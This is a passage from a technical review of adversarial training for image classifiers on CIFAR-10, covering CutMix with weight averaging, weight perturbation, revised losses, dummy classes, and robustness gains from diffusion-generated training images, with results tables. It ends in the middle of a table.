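They attribute this improvement to the fact that a network's errors change more during training than its robust accuracy does. They compared three snapshots from a single run, all with about the same robust accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging the outputs of several snapshots would correct many of these errors. Averaging the snapshots' weights does nearly the same if the outputs change almost linearly from one snapshot to the next, as they tend to after adversarial training.

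Weight averaging only works well if the snapshots being averaged are about equally good. Under robust overfitting, the later snapshots are worse, and the earlier ones gradually count for less in the average. Averaging therefore needs an augmentation that keeps robust accuracy level until the end of training, even if it doesn't raise the peak.

CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one training image, pastes it over another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. If a patch from a truck image covers 30% of a horse image, the label becomes 70% horse and 30% truck. Rebuffi and colleagues tested it by training a WRN-28-10 with the TRADES loss for 400 epochs, or 20 million image presentations. They chose the best version on a separate validation set and attacked it with a mixture of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks and MultiTargeted.

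| Augmentation (WRN-28-10) | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

Without averaging, CutMix was about a point worse than cropping, so earlier groups had understandably given up on such methods. Averaging added about five points to CutMix and less than one to cropping, which put CutMix three points ahead.

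A test of the averaging period supports the explanation. With cropping, the best value of τ was 0.9925, which limits the average to little more than the last 130 updates. Longer averages included too many overfitted snapshots. With CutMix, longer averages always gave better results. The row without augmentation is harder to explain, because averaging added more than seven points even though a network that sees the same images in every epoch should overfit most. Averaging must therefore do more than combine equally good snapshots.

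The choice of augmentation also mattered. MixUp with averaging beat cropping by only 0.9 points, and it worked best when one of the two blended images was barely visible. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that robust classifiers need fine local detail, which blending destroys but a pasted patch keeps intact within it. Consistent with this, reducing the number of colour levels or inverting the colours harmed robustness.

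CutMix also improved robustness with a larger network and on other datasets. On a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights compared with 36 million for the WRN-28-10, it raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07%. The 57.14% came from a 2020 recipe by Gowal and colleagues that already included averaging, and was the best result without extra data at the time. On CIFAR-100, the same network improved from 30.03% to 32.43% under AutoAttack. On SVHN, CutMix added only half a point to a WRN-28-10, probably because many of the photographs show several digits, and a pasted patch can contain a digit other than the labeled one.

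An earlier preprint of this work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), compared the 2020 recipe with and without unlabelled photographs. Robust accuracy was 65.87% with the photographs, nearly nine points higher than without them. Adding CutMix closed about a third of this gap without new images. However, the network trained with the photographs had not used CutMix, which might have improved it too.

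The preprint also offers a reason why augmentation might not close the rest of the gap. Rebuffi and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity to find the closest original image to each of 10,000 augmented images. Images made with MixUp, Cutout or CutMix were mostly closest to a training image. Photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images were often closest to a test image, so they covered kinds of pictures that the training set had missed. Images patched together from training images can do this only to a limited extent.

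### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, which Dongxian Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, attacks the network's own weights as well as the images. It extends the formula of Mądry and colleagues with a change v to the weights:

min over θ of max over v of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch, the training algorithm first finds the altered images in the usual way. It then finds the change v to the weights that raises the loss on those images further, with v limited in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights θ + v, uses it for the update and removes the shift. The attack on the weights adds little computation, about one forward and backward pass on top of the ten or so for the images.

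A network can fit its training images so exactly that its loss on them is low only at one precise setting of the weights and rises steeply around it. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is meant to avoid this by steering training towards a flat region, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Networks trained this way tend to do better on new images. On RobustBench, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES and AWP scores 56.17% under AutoAttack, compared with about 53% for the original TRADES model, which has the same architecture.

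Rebuffi and colleagues note that weight averaging also tends to end in flatter regions of the loss landscape. The two methods may overlap, so their gains may not add up.

### Softer labels and a revised loss

Adversarial training uses the same label for an image and every altered version of it. If a photograph shows a cat that looks rather like a dog, the network is trained to classify it as a cat with full certainty, even after an attacker has altered the image to make "dog" a more likely prediction. One explanation of robust overfitting is that the network can only learn to do this by memorising such photographs.

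Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) replaces hard labels with softer ones from an averaged copy of the network. For a picture of a cat, the averaged copy might give the cat 75%, the dog 20% and the other classes 5%. ADR mixes these values with the true label and changes the balance as training proceeds. The network still learns that the picture shows a cat, but it no longer has to be completely certain when the picture is altered.

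ADR's advantage depends on the baseline. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists ADR's published score as 50.38% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, compared with 46.74% for the paper's own plain adversarial training of the same network. But when Huang and colleagues compared methods on a WRN-34-10 without generated images, ADR scored 55.26% and the plain baseline 55.27%. That baseline is about two points above the original TRADES model, so better training settings may already provide most of ADR's benefit.

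Another approach is to change the loss that TRADES uses to compare clean and altered images. TRADES measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the network's raw scores for the clean image, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Let n and q be the scores and probabilities for the altered image. The gradient with respect to an altered score nᵢ is then

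qᵢ − pᵢ

This is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, with the clean prediction as a soft label. It pulls the altered prediction towards the clean one. The gradient with respect to a clean score mᵢ is quite different:

pᵢ · Σⱼ pⱼ · [ (mᵢ − mⱼ) − (nᵢ − nⱼ) ]

It compares differences between scores. Suppose the clean image scores 5 for cat and 3 for dog, and the altered one scores 4 for each. The gap is 2 in the clean image and 0 in the altered one, and the gradient step narrows the clean gap toward 0. The factors pᵢ and pⱼ give the most weight to pairs of classes with high predicted probabilities.

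The divergence therefore contains two separate mechanisms, and the comparison of score differences adjusts only the scores for the clean image. Jiequan Cui and colleagues proposed an improved Kullback–Leibler loss, or IKL, that lets this comparison adjust the scores for the altered image as well. IKL also takes the weights from the network's average prediction for a class, because a single prediction may be wrong. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, IKL reached 57.15%, almost two points above the plain baseline.

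Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives other candidate losses for adversarial training. They are smooth and come with a mathematical guarantee that a network close to minimising the loss is also close to the lowest possible error under attack. Zhong reports higher clean and robust accuracy than with TRADES in every setting compared, with three training runs for each.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reference that altered images are trained to match. Some earlier methods based this reference on inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network more confident in the right answer. Luo and colleagues found that the added confidence often comes from the background. Their method, HICAT, estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads the network and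 corrects the scores accordingly. They report gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet over baselines with the same networks, data settings and schedules. HICAT uses a pretrained robust network from RobustBench to separate objects from backgrounds, so whether it strictly counts as training without extra data depends on what that network was trained on.

### Dummy classes

Wang and colleagues question the assumption behind all these methods that a classifier should put an altered image of a cat in the same class as the original. They trained a ResNet-18 with each of four methods and attacked all four networks. For more than 80% of the test images, the attack either failed against all four networks or succeeded against all four. They conclude that the shared training goal is too strict for some images. But the same pattern would appear if some images were simply harder to recognise.

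The DUCAT method gives every class a matching dummy class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. From epoch 105 of 130, the network learns to put altered cat images in the dummy cat class. The target for an unaltered cat image is 75% cat and 25% dummy cat, which keeps the two classes connected. When the trained network classifies an image, a final step outside the network converts dummy classes back into real ones, so both cat classes count as "cat".

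With a ResNet-18, DUCAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%, and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 88.8%. No other method without extra data has come close to adding this much robustness to a network of this size. If the figure is right, a small network trained with DUCAT's dummy classes is more robust than a WRN-34-10 trained with CutMix.

The final step makes the figure doubtful. An attack usually succeeds when another output scores higher than the correct class. In a DUCAT network, the easiest output to push that high is often the correct class's dummy, but then the attack fails because the final step converts the dummy back to the correct class. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its weights but not which outputs are paired. They argue that the pairing is not part of the network and that a defender could put the outputs in any order.

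This is a weak defence against a white-box attacker, who can run the network as often as they like. The attacker could probably find each class's twin by testing a few slightly altered photographs of that class, and Wang and colleagues accept that repeated queries could reveal the pairs. Adding the two probabilities in each pair would then give an ordinary ten-class classifier with usable gradients, on which AutoAttack could run directly.

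Wang and colleagues did not report such a test. Their closest check was a ten-step PGD attack targeting a randomly chosen class, which is weak because a random class is usually a difficult target. The plain ResNet-18 scored 73.0% against it, compared with 51.8% against the ordinary ten-step attack. DUCAT lost its advantage even against this weak attack. With dummy classes, the network scored 70.2% when the target was a real class and 70.8% when it was a dummy class, both slightly lower than the plain network's score.

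The pattern is similar across the four training methods combined with DUCAT. Under the ordinary PGD attack, dummy classes added 8 points on average. When the attack aimed at random classes, the averages with and without dummy classes were within 0.2 points of each other. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from attacks that stop at a dummy class. The 58.61% score measures robustness against an attacker who ignores the pairing between real and dummy classes, so it is not comparable with scores from networks without dummy classes.

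An experiment with a simpler version points to the same risk. When Wang and colleagues treated clean and altered images as separate classes, the network did very well against the PGD attack used in its training but collapsed under AutoAttack. Softer targets prevented that collapse, but AutoAttack still did not use the pairing.

### The scores since 2020

The following results are all for CIFAR-10 models trained without extra real data or generated images, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. "AA+MT" stands for a mixture of AutoAttack's PGD attacks and MultiTargeted. This mixture usually gives nearly the same result as AutoAttack.

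| Method | Network | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training (Wang and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 130 | 46.74% | AutoAttack |
| ADR | ResNet-18 | – | 50.38% | AutoAttack |
| CutMix and averaging (Rebuffi and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 400 | 52.28% | AA+MT |
| DUCAT (Wang and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 130 | 58.61% | AutoAttack, pairing hidden |
| TRADES and AWP (2020) | WRN-34-10 | – | 56.17% | AutoAttack |
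| CutMix and averaging (Rebuffi and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | 400 | 58.09% | AA+MT |
| Plain baseline (Huang and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | – | 55.27% | AutoAttack |
| ADR (Huang and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | – | 55.26% | AutoAttack |
| IKL (Huang and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | – | 57.15% | AutoAttack |
| Crops and averaging (2020) | WRN-70-16 | – | 57.14% | AA+MT |
| CutMix and averaging (Rebuffi and colleagues) | WRN-70-16 | 400 | 60.07% | AA+MT |

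Wang and colleagues estimate that the best robust accuracy has risen by only about one percentage point a year since 2018. They leave generated images out of their main comparison, partly because of the resources they require. The highest of these WRN-34-10 results dates from 2021. Several quite different remedies have brought this network to between 56% and 58%, as we would expect if having only 50,000 photographs limited how robust a classifier could be.

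Published scores are weak evidence for a ceiling on the robustness achievable with the original images alone. In their 2021 preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues wrote that progress from new training methods had slowed dramatically over the previous two years. They then gained three points by combining two known techniques. Since then, according to Huang and colleagues, most efforts to improve adversarial training have gone into generated images. With less work on the original images alone, progress would likely be slower even without a ceiling.

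The results also come from different networks, training lengths and attacks, so they do not show how robust a network trained with several of these methods would be. CutMix, AWP and a revised loss change different parts of training, and some of their gains may add up, though others may overlap, as the result for ADR suggests.

Larger networks also continued to help. With the same CutMix recipe, robust accuracy was 57.50% for the WRN-28-10, 58.09% for the WRN-34-10, 59.25% for the WRN-34-20 and 60.07% for the WRN-70-16. The WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many weights as the WRN-28-10 but scored only 2.6 points higher. Still, the largest network did best, so compute was limiting the score at least in part.

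The 2020 recipe reached 65.87% when it also used unlabelled photographs, almost six points more than the best CutMix result. A classifier of this kind can therefore be more robust than any that researchers have trained this way on the 50,000 images alone, so the size of the network does not explain the whole shortfall.

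## A hundred million generated images, and images of random noise

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) closed the gap between classifiers trained with outside photographs and those trained on only the 50,000 original images. They trained generators on the originals and used them to supply up to 100 million pictures for adversarial training. Even coloured blurs, produced by a crude statistical fit in place of a generator, made the classifier slightly more robust.

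### Generate, label and mix

The method follows the robust self-training of Carmon and colleagues, with a generator in place of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. It starts with two networks trained on the 50,000 originals: a generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier. The classifier is a WRN-28-10 that labels 95.68% of test images correctly. The generator produces pictures, and the classifier gives each one a pseudo-label, until there are 100,000 for each of the ten classes. (Some generators take a class as input, so their pictures come with labels.) The robust classifier then trains on both kinds of image:

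min over θ of α · E_real [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (1 − α) · E_gen [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, f₀(x)) ]

The first average is over original images with their true labels y, and the second is over generated images with the labels f₀(x) from the ordinary classifier. The mixing factor α is the share of original images in each batch. At α = 1 this is normal adversarial training, and at α = 0 the robust classifier is trained only on generated images.

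Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss with weight averaging and trained for the equivalent of 400 CIFAR-10 epochs, or 20 million image presentations. They kept this total the same when they added a million generated images. If α, the share of presentations that are original images, is 0.3, for example, each original appears 120 times instead of 400, and each generated image appears 14 times. Longer training therefore cannot explain the gains from the first million generated images.

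### Four generators compared

The most useful generator was DDPM, short for denoising diffusion probabilistic model, an early diffusion model that newer ones have since overtaken. In training, it takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise z:

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · z

The number a is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The network learns to estimate z from the noisy image, and it subtracts a little of this estimate at each step when it generates a picture.

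BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to turn images into short codes and back, and generates images from random codes.

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each source, at several mixing ratios. They also took 10,000 images from each source and used the features of a standard image-recognition network to find each one's closest match among 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and the other generated images. Ideally, each of these three groups would supply a third of the matches. The table gives robust accuracy under the AA+MT attacks at the best mixing ratio. Without generated images, the same network scored 54.44%.

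| Source of the pictures | FID | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Closest to another generated picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Gaussian | 117.6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.73% |

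FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, ranks StyleGAN2 slightly ahead of DDPM, but the DDPM images gave 2.6 points more robust accuracy. A known flaw of FID is that a generator that copied the training set would score almost perfectly. The closest-match test would detect such copying, and it ranks DDPM first, though only slightly ahead of StyleGAN2.

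The best mixing ratio differed between generators. With DDPM, a robust classifier trained on generated pictures alone reached 58.43%, four points more than one trained on the originals alone. BigGAN pictures alone gave only 43.34%. That classifier was about 52 points more robust on new BigGAN pictures than on real test images, while the gap for DDPM was 5.7 points. BigGAN's pictures were probably too similar to each other, so the classifier learned to handle little besides them.

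### Which generators pass on robustness

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, worked on the same idea independently and tried to predict which generator would help most. They define the robustness Rob(h, D) of a classifier h as the average distance from an image in distribution D to the nearest one that h gets wrong. For real images D and generated images D̃ with the same mix of classes, they prove that

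|Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ cwd(D, D̃)

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing real and generated images within each class. To prove the bound, note that an attacker can fool the classifier on a real image by changing it into its generated partner and then into the partner's nearest adversarial example. The distance from the real image to its nearest adversarial example is therefore at most the partner's distance to its own, plus the distance between the two images. The same argument works with the two images swapped.

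This distance is hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues use a substitute called ARC. They train a network to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker alters both within a limit ε. Without an attacker, a ResNet-18 was right at least 98% of the time for every generator they tried, so the task is too easy to be informative. As ε grows, the network's accuracy falls towards the 50% expected from guessing, and it falls sooner if the generated images are close to the real ones. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line, so a smaller value means the generated images are closer to the real ones.

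To test the measure, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, without any of the original images, and attacked it on real test images. The same network trained on the 50,000 originals scored 48.7%.

| Generator | Labels from | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Separate classifier | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | Generator | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
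| WGAN-ALP | Separate classifier | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | Separate classifier | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Generator | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | Generator | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | Generator | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC puts all seven generators in the right order, whereas FID is off by 1.7 places on average. But seven is a small sample, and the generators' images were not all labeled the same way. The three generators without labels of their own came first, third and fourth, and a classifier that is 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10's test images labeled their images. Better labels could explain part of their lead, but not why ARC predicts the order so well, since ARC never uses the labels.

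For their main result, Sehwag and colleagues sampled 15 million DDPM images, kept the 10 million that were hardest to tell from real ones, and trained a WRN-34-10 on these and the originals in equal numbers. It scored 60.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 60.3% for a random 10 million. The gain is 7.5 points over their baseline, the original TRADES model, which scored 53.1%. But Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with CutMix for the same number of image presentations, about 20 million, and it reached 58.09% without generated images. The gain over this stronger baseline is about 2.5 points.

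StyleGAN images gave 52.5% in the same set-up, slightly worse than using no generated images, although Gowal and colleagues gained 3.7 points from StyleGAN2. The difference may be due to how real and generated images were mixed, since Gowal and colleagues looked for the best ratio for each generator, whereas Sehwag and colleagues used one weighting throughout.

Certified accuracy improved too. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, a WRN-28-10 reached 66.2% with 10 million generated images, 2.4 percentage points more than Carmon and colleagues achieved with 500,000 photographs.

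### A hundred million pictures

Gowal and colleagues then increased the pool from 1 million DDPM images to 100 million and trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400. The table compares their results with those of the CutMix recipe, which came from the same laboratory and used the same attacks.

| Network | Originals only | Originals with CutMix | 1 million generated | 100 million generated, trained five times as long |
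|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | 52.28% | – | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 60.07% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

Under AutoAttack alone, the two larger networks in the last column scored 63.44% and 66.11%. The higher score came from the WRN-70-16 and slightly exceeded the 65.87% that the same architecture reached in 2020 with outside photographs. Even the much smaller ResNet-18 beat the WRN-70-16 trained only on the original images.

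The reported improvement is 8.96 points, from 57.14% to 66.10%. CutMix alone accounts for almost 3 of these points. With the same number of training images, counting repeats, adding a million generated images raises the CutMix score by 3.5 points for the WRN-70-16 and 3.2 for the WRN-28-10. The last 2.5 points or so come from using a hundred times as many generated images and training five times as long. Gowal and colleagues did not separate these two effects, which would have required also training for 2,000 epochs on the smaller pool. The 2021 preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues, also an early version of this work, had reached 64.20% without outside data.

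With a million generated images, the WRN-70-16 reached 33.49% on CIFAR-100, about one point above its CutMix score. On SVHN, generated images added four points, far more than CutMix did. They added five points on TinyImageNet, but it is harder to say that this gain came without extra data, because the generator had trained on all of ImageNet, which contains many more photographs than TinyImageNet.

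Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on four graphics processors to generate a million CIFAR-10 pictures, with 250 denoising steps per picture. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) estimate in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* that 100 million would take more than 99 days at about this speed. Gowal and colleagues published their pictures, so later users don't have to generate them again.

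### Pictures from a fitted Gaussian

The crudest generator in the comparison fits a Gaussian distribution to each class of images and uses no neural network. Gowal and colleagues first used principal component analysis to describe each of a class's 5,000 training images by 200 numbers instead of 3,072. These numbers capture the directions in which the images of that class vary most, which are mainly broad patches of colour and brightness. The researchers then computed the mean and covariance (how the numbers vary together), drew new sets of 200 numbers from the matching Gaussian, and turned them back into images in which a person would not recognise a horse or a ship.

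They drew 100,000 of these blurs per class and had the ordinary classifier label them. Robust accuracy improved at every share of original images between 50% and 90%. It was highest with 80% originals, at 55.37%, which is 0.93 points above the baseline. When originals made up less than half of the mix, the blurs lowered robust accuracy.

The gain of 0.93 points is small but probably real. Ten baseline networks averaged 54.44% with a spread of 0.39 points, so the gain is more than twice the usual variation between runs. Picking the best of several ratios exaggerates the gain somewhat, but there were gains at every ratio over a wide range, which would be unlikely if the blurs had no effect.

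### When generated pictures are enough

Gowal and colleagues explain this result with a set of sufficient conditions. Let X be the set of realistic images, f* the function that gives their true labels, and f₀ the ordinary classifier used to assign pseudo-labels. For any set of images W, μ(W) is the probability that a real image falls in W, and μ̂(W) is the probability that a generated one does.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
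|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels | f₀(x) = f*(x) for all x in X | The ordinary classifier is right about every realistic image |
| Matching distribution | μ̂(W) = μ(W) for all measurable W ⊆ X | Each kind of realistic image is as common among generated images as among real ones |
| No adversarial samples | μ̂(W) = 0 for W = { x + δ : x in X, δ in S, f₀(x + δ) ≠ f₀(x) } | The generator never produces an image that is an adversarial example for the ordinary classifier |
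| Coverage | μ̂(W) > 0 for all open W ⊆ X | Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing, however small |

If the labels are accurate and the distributions match, training on generated images is the same problem as training on unlimited real ones, so the best solution is the same for a network of any size. For a network of unlimited capacity, accurate labels, coverage and the absence of adversarial samples are enough, even if the distributions differ. Without adversarial samples, no generated image has a label that conflicts with a nearby realistic image, so the network can reduce its worst-case error on generated images to zero. Coverage means that the generated images include the realistic ones, so the error on those must then be zero too.

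The argument also assumes that no two realistic images of different classes lie within the perturbation limit of each other. It describes an ideal case with unlimited images and computing power, and does not predict how much a finite number of images will help.

Gowal and colleagues tested the role of capacity by treating BigGAN pictures as the real data. They trained networks on a mixture of 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN pictures, then tested them on new BigGAN pictures. When the 1% covered all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17 points more robust than a ResNet-18. Large networks can therefore learn much more than small ones from a few relevant pictures among many irrelevant ones. The larger network also gained more on ImageNet, where 5 million generated pictures added 0.9 points to a ResNet-152 after 200 epochs and only 0.2 to a ResNet-50.

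### Why blurs might help

Coverage in the strict sense cannot explain the gain from the fitted Gaussian. The generated images for each class vary in only 200 directions out of 3,072, so they contain none of the fine detail of a photograph. A small enough neighbourhood around almost any real photograph therefore has no chance of containing a generated image, and the coverage condition fails. Even within those 200 directions, the closest-match test shows that a million samples are all far from most photographs. A looser form of coverage might still explain the gain, because the blurred images may teach the classifier to respond steadily to broad changes of colour and brightness.

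The pseudo-labels could also pass on some of what the ordinary classifier has learned, and that classifier is far more accurate on unaltered images than a robust one. To see how much the labels matter, Gowal and colleagues labelled the DDPM pictures with less accurate classifiers. With a labeller that was right on only 74.47% of test images, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, keeping more than half of the full gain. That labeller was less accurate on unaltered images than adversarially trained networks, which usually get about 85% right. Better labels clearly help, but most of the benefit of DDPM pictures does not depend on a highly accurate labeller. Nobody ran the same test on the blurs.

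Regularisation is the simplest explanation. Any extra task that stops the network from memorising its 50,000 images might improve robustness a little, and replacing a fifth of each batch also shows the network each original less often. The baseline already used early stopping and weight averaging, so the blurs must do something beyond preventing a late decline. VDVAE and BigGAN pictures look far more realistic than the blurs but gave only 0.1 and 0.6 points more. Almost any pictures with some relation to the classes therefore seem to add about one point.

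Carmon and colleagues, however, got almost no gain from random photographs, which should also have worked as a regulariser. They used a smaller network and filled half of each batch with added pictures, so the two results may not conflict. Training on the same blurs with shuffled labels would be a more direct test. If the gain remained, the labels could not be its source. Regularisation of this kind accounts for about one of the six points that DDPM pictures added.

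### How the same 50,000 photographs can yield more

All of the generator's information about horses and trucks comes from the training images. Its only other input is random numbers, which contain no information about either. So a million generated images can't contain more evidence about the world than the 50,000 training images do.

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, generated data add nothing. The obvious generator for this problem uses the learner's weights w as its estimate of the class average and produces new inputs y · w + σ · g. Averaging a large number of these cancels the noise and returns w, the classifier the learner already had. The method of Carmon and colleagues worked in this model because their unlabelled inputs came from the true distribution.

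A learner that already uses all the information in its examples thus gains nothing from a generator. Adversarially trained networks do gain, so they must leave some of the information in the 50,000 photographs unused. A diffusion model extracts more of it because it has different built-in assumptions. If it minimised its training error exactly, it would only reproduce the training photographs. In practice, it learns a smoother solution and produces pictures that lie between and around them. The closest real image to a DDPM picture was a test image as often as a training image, which is good evidence that the pictures are new and that this smoothing suits real photographs. The generator adds its built-in assumptions, which affect the classifier through the generated pictures.

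This account predicts larger gains where overfitting is worse. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) derives guarantees for a generator and classifier trained on the same set. The guarantees improve significantly when that set is small and overfitting is severe; otherwise, added pictures may even do harm. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, measured ordinary accuracy with four generators, four kinds of classifier and six datasets. Generated pictures sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and conventional augmentation matched most of the largest gains at the same number of training steps. In their theory, the gain cannot exceed the gap between the original classifier's error and the lowest error its type of network can reach. This gap is probably much larger in adversarial training, where networks are far more robust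 on training images than on new ones. Conventional augmentation recovers a good part of the gain there too. For the WRN-28-10, CutMix adds 3.1 points, compared with 6.3 from DDPM pictures.

Generator quality also matters more against a stronger attack. In a statistical analysis, Xing, Song and Cheng (*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness*, 2022) find that a good generator helps greatly when the attack is strong, while a poor one still helps somewhat.

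A less faithful generator can be more useful for robustness. Ouyang and colleagues return to the Gaussian model and ask which generated inputs would produce the most robust linear classifier. If every entry of the class average is larger than ε, the best generated data have an average proportional to the true one with ε subtracted from each entry. Suppose two entries are 1 and 0.3 and ε is 0.25. Faithful data would lead the classifier to weight them 1 to 0.3, while the best data would lead it to weight them 0.75 to 0.05, so that it almost ignores the entry an attacker can nearly erase. Moving the two generated classes further apart also improves robustness. But choosing such data requires knowing the true averages, which a generator trained on 50,000 photographs can only estimate.

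## Better generators in place of more images

Gowal and colleagues needed 100 million DDPM images for their best results, a hundred times as many as in their basic recipe. Diffusion models improved quickly over the next two years. For a mid-sized network and a short training run, switching to a better generator helped about as much as using a hundred times as many images.

### A newer generator in the same pipeline

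In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) treated a diffusion model as a set of separate design choices and improved several of them in both training and sampling. Their model, EDM, reached an FID of 1.97 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.17 for DDPM. When given the class as an input, EDM reached 1.79. It needed only 35 passes through its network per image. The new sampling procedure also lowered the FID of an existing network for small ImageNet pictures from 2.07 to 1.55 without retraining.

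Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the DDPM images with EDM images and changed little else. (DUCAT's first author is a different Wang.) They built on the code of Rebuffi and colleagues, with the TRADES loss, weight averaging and the usual WideResNets. Their generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and took the class as an input, so every generated image came with a label.

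In their basic experiment, they generated 5 million images, scored each with an ordinary WRN-28-10 classifier and kept the top-scoring fifth of each class. They then trained a robust WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on batches of 30% original and 70% generated images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.35%, with a spread of 0.12 points over five runs. Gowal and colleagues had reached 63.38% with the same architecture, using 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. The EDM images therefore gave about the same robust accuracy after training on a hundredth as many generated images for a fifth as many epochs. Clean accuracy was higher, at 91.1% compared with 87.5%.

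The ratio of a hundred to one somewhat overstates the improvement, because the generator had to produce 5 million pictures to supply the best million. If all 5 million are counted, the ratio is twenty to one. Wang and colleagues did not report a run with a million randomly chosen pictures, so their result does not separate the effect of the generator from the effect of selecting the best pictures. They generated 5 million pictures in about 11 hours on four graphics processors, about eleven times as fast per picture as Sehwag and colleagues had managed with DDPM on four processors that may have been slower.

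### What made the new pictures better

A WRN-28-10 trained with a million DDPM images had reached 60.73%, so the new recipe gained 2.6 points with the same number of generated images. Not all of this gain came from more realistic images. For a cleaner comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained the WRN-28-10 on images from an older diffusion model and on EDM images of varying quality, using a million generated images in each run.

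| Source of the pictures | Labels from | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older diffusion model, original sampler | Separate classifier | 10.06 | 60.53% |
| Older diffusion model, EDM's sampler | Separate classifier | 2.98 | 61.46% |
| EDM without class input, 5 steps | Separate classifier | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| EDM without class input, 20 steps | Separate classifier | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| EDM with class input, 5 steps | Generator | 35.54 | 57.78% |
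| EDM with class input, 10 steps | Generator | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| EDM with class input, 20 steps | Generator | 1.82 | 63.35% |

The older model with EDM's sampler has about the same FID as DDPM and gives 61.46%. Switching to EDM without the class input adds one point, and the class input adds another 0.9. Differences in training probably account for the remaining 0.7 points between 60.73% and 61.46%. For example, Wang and colleagues used slightly softened labels, which added half a point in their own test.

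They conclude that a lower FID leads to higher robust accuracy. This holds within each version of EDM, where 20 sampling steps gave both the lowest FID and the highest robust accuracy. It doesn't hold between the two versions, because ten steps with the class input gave a worse FID than 20 steps without it, but slightly higher robust accuracy. Labeling errors may explain this. The separate classifier is right about 96% of the time on real test images, so it probably mislabels some generated ones, while a generator with the class input usually produces an image of the class it is given.

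The other datasets also suggest that FID is not the whole explanation. EDM lowered the FID by about 3.5 on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With a million images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 35.65%, more than four points above an earlier result with DDPM images and the same training length, but on SVHN the gain was less than one point. The CIFAR-100 images were selected in the same way as the CIFAR-10 images, and the SVHN images were not. Labels may also matter more on CIFAR-100, because an ordinary classifier misclassifies about one in five of the CIFAR-100 test images.

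### Pool size and robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of EDM images, training the WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs each time. The table gives robust accuracy at the best epoch, chosen using separate validation images, and at the end of training.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | At the end |
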